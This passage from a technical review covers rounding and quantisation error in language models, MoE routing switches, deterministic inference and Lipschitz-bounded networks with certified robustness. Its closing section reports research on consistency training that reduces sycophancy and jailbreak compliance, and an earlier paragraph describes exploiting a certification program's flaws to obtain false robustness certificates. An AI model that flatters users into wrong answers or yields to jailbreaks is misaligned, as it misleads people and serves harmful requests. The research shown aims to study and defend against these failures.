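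The ratios behind those enormous means are huge because the steps are tiny, as Islam and colleagues note. The means therefore do not show that the network has a gain in the millions. For example, if a step of 10⁻¹¹ changes the last digit of a stored input and the resulting rounding differences move the output by 0.0001, the ratio is 10 million. The same movement after a step of 0.1 would give a ratio of 0.001. The largest total drift of the output in these tests was only about 0.015.

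When they estimated Llama's sensitivity along its most sensitive direction from a single pair of runs, they got more than 900, above the theoretical limit of 615 for very small perturbations. Their proposed remedy, averaging over 100 slightly different inputs, brought the estimate down to about 600, which suggests that the excess was a measurement artefact. Averaging improves the measurement of the model's sensitivity but does not make an individual answer more reproducible.

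Rounding differences can change the winning token when the top two logits are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues constructed an input with such a near-tie and tested a grid of perturbations no larger than 10⁻⁸ in each of two directions. The winning token differed in 15% to 16% of pairs of neighbouring grid points, compared with the 50% expected from independent coin tosses. This test does not measure how often near-ties occur. On ordinary prompts, the average margin was between 0.54 and 0.98, and in three of the four combinations of model and prompt set it stayed the same to four decimal places.

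In the constant regime, rounding can also erase differences, so that two slightly different input vectors give exactly the same output. The injectivity theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes exact arithmetic. However, the vectors of actual tokens are normally much further apart than 10⁻¹⁰.

### When a tiny difference selects another expert

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, a tiny difference can have a large effect long before the model chooses a token. Each feed-forward block consists of many smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run.

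Suppose the router chooses two experts, and experts 2, 7 and 8 have scores of 2.1, 1.501 and 1.5. The model runs experts 2 and 7 and, after a softmax over their scores, gives them weights of about 65% and 35%. If rounding raises expert 8's score by 0.002, expert 8 replaces expert 7, and 35% of the block's output comes from a different network. The jump in the output does not shrink with the change in score that causes it, so the block has no finite Lipschitz constant, even between ordinary inputs. Whether a jump occurs depends on the routing margin, which *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines as the gap between the scores of the last expert chosen and the first one left out.

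Such switches are common. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B, then processed the same text with the separate program used for training. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different choice in at least one layer.

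The effect on the output was usually small, probably because switches happen at the cutoff, where the chosen expert has the lowest weight. The KL divergence between the two programs' token probabilities was 0.0015 for the MoE model and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, which has no experts. But tokens whose probability at least doubled or halved were about ten times as common in the MoE model as in Qwen3-8B.

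Different model sizes could explain part of that gap, but Ma and colleagues also tested routing directly. When they made the second program reuse the first one's expert choices, the divergence halved to 0.00075. Two different programs probably disagree more than two runs of the same program, so the 94% figure does not apply to ordinary repeated requests. Qwen3-235B, which gave 80 versions of the Feynman answer, is also an MoE model, so expert switches may have contributed to that variety.

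These disagreements can disrupt reinforcement learning, in which one program generates answers and another uses them to adjust the weights. The training method assumes that both programs assign the same probabilities. Ma and colleagues found that reusing the recorded expert choices prevented training from collapsing and slowed it by 3.45%. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small MoE model, calls this technique the most important MoE-specific change for stable reinforcement learning. However, *Miles v0.1* (2026), which documents a training system, reports that several of the system's MoE recipes use the technique but its main example run does not.

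### Much larger errors from quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. This introduces errors at every layer that are far larger than ordinary rounding errors. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) applies the worst-case bound for residual blocks to these errors, so each block multiplies an error's length by at most 1 + c. With 32 blocks, c = 0.1 and an error of length 1 from each block, the bound on the total error is about 201. If the errors were at right angles to each other and no block changed their length, the total would be about 5.7.

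In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) measured how rounding errors accumulated in Qwen3-32B after most of its weights were rounded to a four-bit format. Rounding changed a typical weight matrix by roughly 9% of its magnitude. After 64 layers, the relative distance between the original and quantised hidden states was about 0.15 on one collection of web text and about 0.25 on average over three datasets. The most probable token changed at 8% to 13% of positions, yet average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points.

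These two results are compatible because the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, in which a model can often switch between plausible next words without changing its answer. Freely generated text would be much less stable. If each token had an independent 8.3% chance of changing, only about 18% of answers would still be identical after 20 tokens.

The trained weights limit the growth of the error. With random weights, rounding changed the matrices by almost the same relative amount, but the final hidden error was 5.5 times as long. Chen and colleagues explain the difference with the formula

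‖Δh_new‖² = ‖Δh‖² + ‖Δu‖² + 2Δh·Δu,

where Δh is the error that a block inherits and Δu is the error in what the block adds. The last term is negative when the new error points against the old one. In the trained model, it cancelled about half of the new errors' contribution over the first 48 layers, whereas in the random model it was almost zero.

To test whether this cancellation matters, Chen and colleagues altered the errors in layers 17 to 48 while the model ran. When they rotated each new error to be at right angles to the inherited one, keeping its length the same, the final relative error almost tripled. Each new error, Δu, includes both the block's response to the inherited error and the effect of the block's own rounded weights. The cancellation may therefore reflect the tendency of trained blocks to shrink perturbations, which also appeared in the layer-by-layer measurements.

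Some models tolerate quantisation less well. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* that errors can shrink, persist or grow across layers, and that they grow less in larger models. With one common method at four bits, Qwen3-14B kept 98% of its performance above chance and Qwen3-0.6B kept 71%. At three bits, the figures were 88% and 31%, and at two bits every size they tested kept less than 9%.

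Looped transformers are especially vulnerable to rounding errors because they apply the same quantised layers again to a state that already contains errors. *LoopQuant* (2026) tested two looped Ouro models with four-bit weights and activations. With conventional quantisation methods, the relative error could exceed 1.2 after the first pass through the loop, not far below the 1.4 typical of unrelated vectors.

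### Typical errors and worst cases

Repeated runs are good evidence of how often rounding changes an answer with particular prompts, software and hardware, but much weaker evidence of what the most damaging perturbation of the same size could do. Rounding errors arise in many activations at once, and nobody chooses their directions to change the output, so in this respect they are more like random noise than adversarial perturbations.

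The frequency of a rare change in output is hard to measure. If 50 independent runs give the same answer, the true chance of a different one could be as high as about 6% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). The batch or hardware must also differ between runs, since repeating an identical calculation gives the same result by design.

A rounding error can change a model's answer without growing much if the top two logits are nearly tied. Rounding also adds new errors throughout the network, so the final difference between two runs does not measure how much any single error grew.

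### Remedies and their costs

Running the whole model in FP32 nearly eliminates the variation, but Yuan and colleagues report that it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and in their test fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

Thinking Machines keep the low-precision format but make the order of addition independent of the batch. They rewrote the three operations that involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. In attention, for example, the software splits a sum of 1,000 terms into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, however many requests it is handling. With these changes, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of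 26, and the matrix multiplications alone were about 20% slower.

The developers of the inference software SGLang built a similar mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials in the normal mode, and only one output in every test of the deterministic mode. These methods do not guarantee identical results on different types of GPU. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids the problem by calculating with integers, whose sums do not depend on the order of addition. Expert choices in an MoE model then depend only on the weights and the input.

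Fixing the order of addition makes a network's output repeatable, but it does not make the network less sensitive to small changes in its input. When two tokens are nearly tied, the same prompt produces the same token every time, but a trivial edit to the prompt can still switch the output to the other token.

Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, tries instead to reduce the error in the layers where it is likely to do the most harm. The method estimates each layer's rounding error and how much later layers could amplify it. In the riskiest layers, it raises the small constant that keeps LayerNorm from dividing by nearly zero. In tests on GPT-2, the average final error was about the same as when treating an equal number of randomly chosen layers (0.00124 against 0.00128), but the largest error fell from 0.0085 to 0.0031.

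## Networks trained to keep distances bounded

Researchers can limit a network's gain during training, rather than measure it afterwards, and check whether the outputs become more stable. They usually aim for a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in every layer. The product bound is then at most 1 at any depth, so the representations of two inputs are never further apart than the inputs themselves. The certificate is the margin divided by √2, which can be computed from a single run of the network.

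### Holding a layer to a constant of 1

The simplest method is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm, but this also shrinks the smaller singular values. A matrix with singular values of 3 and 0.5 becomes one with 1 and 0.17. Ten such layers whose singular directions align shrink a difference along the second direction about 60-million-fold, which leaves almost no difference in the outputs to provide a margin. Most designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all 1. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors and preserves every distance, so the product bound for a stack of them is exact.

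An early method used a penalty. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, penalised each weight matrix W in proportion to ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero when the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1. After every training step, they applied one correction,

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW,

which turns each singular value σ into (1 + β)σ − βσ³. With β = 0.5, both 1.2 and 0.8 become about 0.94. Repeating the correction until it converged would have been too slow, so the singular values stayed only close to 1. They also replaced the sum in each residual block with a weighted average. If F has a constant of 1, so does ½x + ½F(x), whereas x + F(x) can double a distance. The networks matched the best accuracy of the time on small photographs and resisted attacks better than ordinary ones. But a norm slightly above 1 in each layer is enough to break a strict guarantee.

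Parameterisation makes the constraint exact. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and a formula converts θ into an orthogonal matrix W, so the layer preserves distances whatever the value of θ. One such formula is W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp(A) is the series I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + ⋯. For a 2 × 2 matrix, θ − θᵀ always has the form [[0, −t], [t, 0]], and W is a rotation by the angle t. Brau and colleagues point out that evaluating the formula and its derivatives for every layer throughout training takes a lot of computation.

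*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids most of this overhead by optimising directly on the set of orthogonal matrices. It starts with an orthogonal matrix W and multiplies it at each step by a small rotation, exp(A), computed from the gradient. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so W stays orthogonal. Because the steps are small, the first three to five terms of the series for exp(A) are usually enough. Omitting the later terms causes slight errors, so after each pass through the training data *LipNeXt* replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

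This method does not work for convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each of four directions and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

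The choice of activation function also affects what a network can compute under a fixed bound. The ReLU network that computes |x| has a product bound of 2, so bringing the bound down to 1 would make it compute |x|/2. LipNeXt instead applies the absolute value directly to three quarters of its channels and leaves the others unchanged.

### Why the margins have to grow as well

A Lipschitz constant of 1 guarantees little by itself, since dividing the logits by the product bound achieves it without changing the certificates. Training has to enlarge the margins relative to the constant. One loss function penalises every image whose margin is below √2·L·ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant and ε is the desired radius. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the target margin is about 0.2. Another loss function subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's logit during training, so the loss is low only if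 that logit originally exceeded the others by more than that amount.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but its decision boundary was only about 0.07 from the image. A 1-Lipschitz network was certified to keep its prediction within a distance of about 0.24, which implies a margin of about 0.34. Its margin was about a thirtieth of the ResNet's, but its certified distance was more than three times the ResNet's distance to the boundary.

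### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly, with a guarantee that no perturbation up to that length changes the answer. Length is Euclidean, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 36/255 is small. It could change one of a CIFAR image's 3,072 colour values by 36 levels out of 255, or all of them by about two thirds of a level.

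The table compares LipNeXt with three earlier designs: Cayley (2021), SLL (2023) and BRONet (2025). All figures are percentages, and none of the networks used extra training data. The LipNeXt model shown has 256 million parameters, and BRONet has 68 to 75 million.

| Images | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
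| | SLL | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| | BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| | LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cayley | 43.3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| | SLL | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 |
| | BRONet | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| | LipNeXt | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL | 32.1 | 23.2 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| | BRONet | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| | LipNeXt | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

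LipNeXt leads in almost every comparison, though SLL certifies more CIFAR-10 images at the largest radius. Some of LipNeXt's lead comes from its size. A 64-million-parameter LipNeXt had about the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as BRONet (81.5%) and certified 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points more images at the three radii.

Extra training images helped more than the new design did. With images from a generative model added to the training set, a 512-million-parameter LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified accuracy of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three radii. BRONet, trained with similar data, reached 87.2% clean accuracy and certified accuracy of 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5%. LipNeXt's lead shrinks from 5.5 points on clean images to 1.3 points at the largest radius. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy,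 so further gains soon require much more data.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for a small and a large radius.

| Radius | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| 36/255 | BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
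| 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the small radius, LipNeXt's lead over BRONet in certified accuracy falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.5 when BRONet also trains on generated images, which LipNeXt did not use. At radius 1, the only Lipschitz network compared with LipNeXt is about a fortieth of its size. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt's layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers made no difference.

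### Certificates and attacks

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, since some stable predictions have too small a certified radius to count. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit, because an attack may miss the most damaging perturbation. Chiron and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10, but at different radii, so the last two columns below are not limits on the same value. They trained each Lipschitz network with a different fixed constant L. Adversarial training, the main alternative, trains a network on images that an attack has altered.

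| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, radius 0.14 | Accuracy under attack, radius 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | – | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | – | 61.9% |
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

Limiting the gain made the outputs more stable, since the attacks succeeded against the ordinary network on almost every image. But the adversarially trained network was more accurate than every Lipschitz network under attack, and more accurate than most of them on clean images. Adversarial training provides no certificate, so a stronger attack could still lower the network's 61.9% accuracy.

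Although one can rescale the logits after training, the choice of L matters because it changes how much larger margins reduce the loss. A certificate of 0.14 requires a margin of about 0.2·L, which is 0.8 for L = 4 and 25.6 for L = 128. With ten classes, a margin of 10 gives the correct class a probability above 99.9%, so at L = 128, increasing the margin from 10 to 25.6 barely reduces the loss. At L = 1, the network cannot produce large margins, so the loss stays high even for easy images, and training probably enlarges their margins at the expense of harder ones.

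The network with L = 128 also shows that certificates can greatly understate stability. They covered 0.8% of images at radius 0.14, yet 32.8% withstood attacks at radius 0.5. If those attacks were close to the worst case, about forty times as many images were stable as were certified.

Randomised smoothing limits the gain of any classifier without restricting its layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and takes a vote. If the two leading classes win with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

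(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues explain that this is a Lipschitz certificate too, because Ψ⁻¹(p) has a constant of at most 1/σ whatever the original classifier does. But the software can only estimate the probabilities by sampling. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and each image takes thousands of runs of the network.

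Certificates from Lipschitz networks can also fail in practice, because they assume exact arithmetic. One widely used program estimated spectral norms with a method that approaches the true value from below, which makes the certified radii too large. Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in this program to build a digit classifier. The program certified the classifier on 98.42% of test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks succeeded well within that distance. LipNeXt's low-precision training raises a similar concern. If each of 32 layers had a norm of 1.01 instead of 1, the network's Lipschitz constant could be nearly 1.4, and its certified radii would be up to 40% too large.

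### Transformers with enforced bounds

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) first compared two simple image networks that both classified about 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The researchers measured the size of a vector by the root mean square of its entries. If size is measured by Euclidean length instead, the bounds are about 0.87 and 435, because the networks have 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs.

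On 2,000 test images, attacks needed larger perturbations to fool the network with the lower bound. This network assigned less confidence to the correct class on unperturbed images, but its confidence and accuracy declined gradually as the perturbations grew, while the other network's dropped sharply. The two networks were also trained with different algorithms, so the bound may not explain the whole difference. Both bounds are products over layers, so the true gains may not differ 500-fold.

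To limit the gain of a transformer, the group replaced each residual sum with

((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·F(x),

where N is the number of layers. They also removed LayerNorm, scaled down the attention scores and capped the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. With a norm cap of 1, the whole transformer has a small bound. With a higher cap, the bound multiplies rapidly. Two matrices of norm 16 give a feed-forward block a constant of up to about 256. For N = 12, the weighted average then has a constant of up to about 22, and twelve such blocks reach 10¹⁶. Attention adds much more, because its bound rises with the possible size of the activations.

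They trained versions with 145 million parameters on web text and measured how often each one predicted the next token correctly.

| Transformer | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline without constraints | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight norms up to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

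The last model matched the baseline after training on four times as much text. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be useful as a certificate, but the weight caps let the models train stably without the usual normalisation. The same design failed to train when the caps were removed.

The activations in the table come from one batch of 393,000 tokens. They show that the model operates far from its worst case, as Newhouse and colleagues argue. They do not measure the model's gain, but they do limit it for the texts in that batch. If no entry exceeds 160 in magnitude, two representations differ by at most 320 in any entry, so a root-mean-square difference of 0.001 between inputs can grow at most 320,000-fold. That gain is very large, but far below 10²⁶⁴.

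### The task, the architecture or the bound

The loss of accuracy could arise because the task requires high gain, because the constrained architecture cannot learn the right function, or because the bound overstates the gain, so training constrains the weights more than necessary.

The bound is clearly part of the problem for the transformers. Their designers capped the size of the token vectors at 1, so two unrelated tokens are about 1.4 apart. With a constant of 10, replacing one token with the other could change the logits by up to about 14 on the same measure, which is more than most changes of prediction require. Predicting text therefore probably does not require a constant above 10. The 21.2% model achieved its bound by constraining every layer, so its true gain may be far below the permitted 10. Newhouse and colleagues did not try tighter methods of computing the bound, such as LipSDP.

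Theory suggests that a Lipschitz transformer need not be too limited to represent the right function. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) build attention and feed-forward layers as gradient descent steps on a convex function. In one dimension, a step of size s down the curve ax²/2 takes x to (1 − sa)x, which never increases the distance between two points as long as s is at most 2/a. They prove that transformers made of such layers can approximate, to any accuracy, every function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the token being processed and a chosen constant C in the surrounding text. The transformers themselves also stay within both constants.

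However, the theorem covers only functions that output a single number, and it does not show that training would find the right weights. The safe step size also depends on the range of inputs each layer receives, which is hard to estimate. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The number of parameters may also limit how smooth a network can be. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters that fits n examples of d numbers each, with some noise in the labels. If the training error is lower than the noise variance σ² by an amount η, then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

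Lip(f) ≥ (η/σ) · √(nd/p).

The CIFAR-10 training set has n = 50,000 images of d = 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. Ignoring the factor η/σ, a model with 1.54 million parameters would need a constant of at least about 10, and one with 154 million could have a constant of about 1. Fitting n examples smoothly takes about nd parameters, which is d times the roughly n parameters needed just to fit them.

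The proof starts with a single function f with Lipschitz constant L. If the inputs have a large dimension d and satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, as evenly distributed points on a sphere do, f stays close to its average on nearly all of them. The chance that f fits n random labels of 1 and −1 is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

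Bubeck and Sellke guessed that ImageNet images effectively vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, and estimated that a robust model would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. They call this estimate highly speculative. The largest LipNeXt model has 2 × 10⁹ parameters. LipNeXt models improve with size, which is consistent with the law but does not confirm it. The law gives the minimum size a network needs to fit noisy training data smoothly. It does not guarantee that a large network will be smooth, and it does not apply to a network that stops training before it fits the noise.

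Later work extends the law. *A Universal Law of Robustness* assumes weights of limited size, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies the case without that limit. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) considers a different family of input distributions. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers also need more parameters than fitting the data requires. It notes that isoperimetry gives a stronger result than a standard concentration bound only for functions whose Lipschitz constant is below roughly √d.

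Network size and training data explain part of the accuracy that image classifiers lose when they are trained to keep distances bounded. The LipNeXt trained with generated images reached 92.7% clean accuracy, close to that of the ordinary network in the table of attacks, which is far smaller and had no extra data. Its certified accuracy still fell by 37 points between a radius of zero and 108/255. No experiment has yet separated how much of that fall comes from images that are close to a class boundary and how much from certified radii that are smaller than the true distance to the boundary.

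### Pulling two prompts together

A Lipschitz constraint applies to all pairs of inputs. Another kind of training brings together the hidden representations of selected pairs that should get the same answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired a plain prompt with a version that contained a misleading addition. In some pairs, the user stated a preference for a wrong answer, which makes models more likely to agree with it (sycophancy). In others, the addition was a jailbreak, text designed to make a model fulfil a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

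Before any training, they copied the plain prompt's activations into the model while it processed the altered prompt, to test whether bringing the two sets of activations closer would reduce sycophancy. Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy in 86% of cases when the activations were replaced at every layer and prompt position, compared with 49% without replacement. Replacing them only at layer 20 gave 65%.

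The weaker result for a single layer is unsurprising, because an exact match in layer 20 guarantees the same probabilities only for the first token of the answer. For later tokens, attention in layers 1 to 20 still uses results computed from the altered prompt.

Activation consistency training is meant to build this replacement into the weights. Its loss is the average squared distance between the residual stream for the altered prompt and the original model's residual stream for the plain prompt. The average covers all layers but only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically. A low average can hide a large local difference. Over 1,000 combinations of layer and position, an average squared distance of 0.01 could mean a distance of 0.1 everywhere, or a distance of about 3.2 in one place and zero elsewhere.

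Irpan and colleagues compared this method with one that doesn't use distances and instead trains the model to answer the altered prompt as it had answered the plain one. They tested both on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. Both also reduced jailbreaks, but training on answers reduced them more. They also found evidence that the two methods change the models' internal processing differently.

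The distance between hidden representations is therefore only loosely linked to behaviour here. Reducing that distance improved behaviour, as it did in the experiments on self-other overlap, but training on the outputs worked as well or better without aiming to reduce the distance. Neither kind of training limits how much later layers amplify differences, so a new jailbreak could change the answer even if it changes the hidden representation only slightly.
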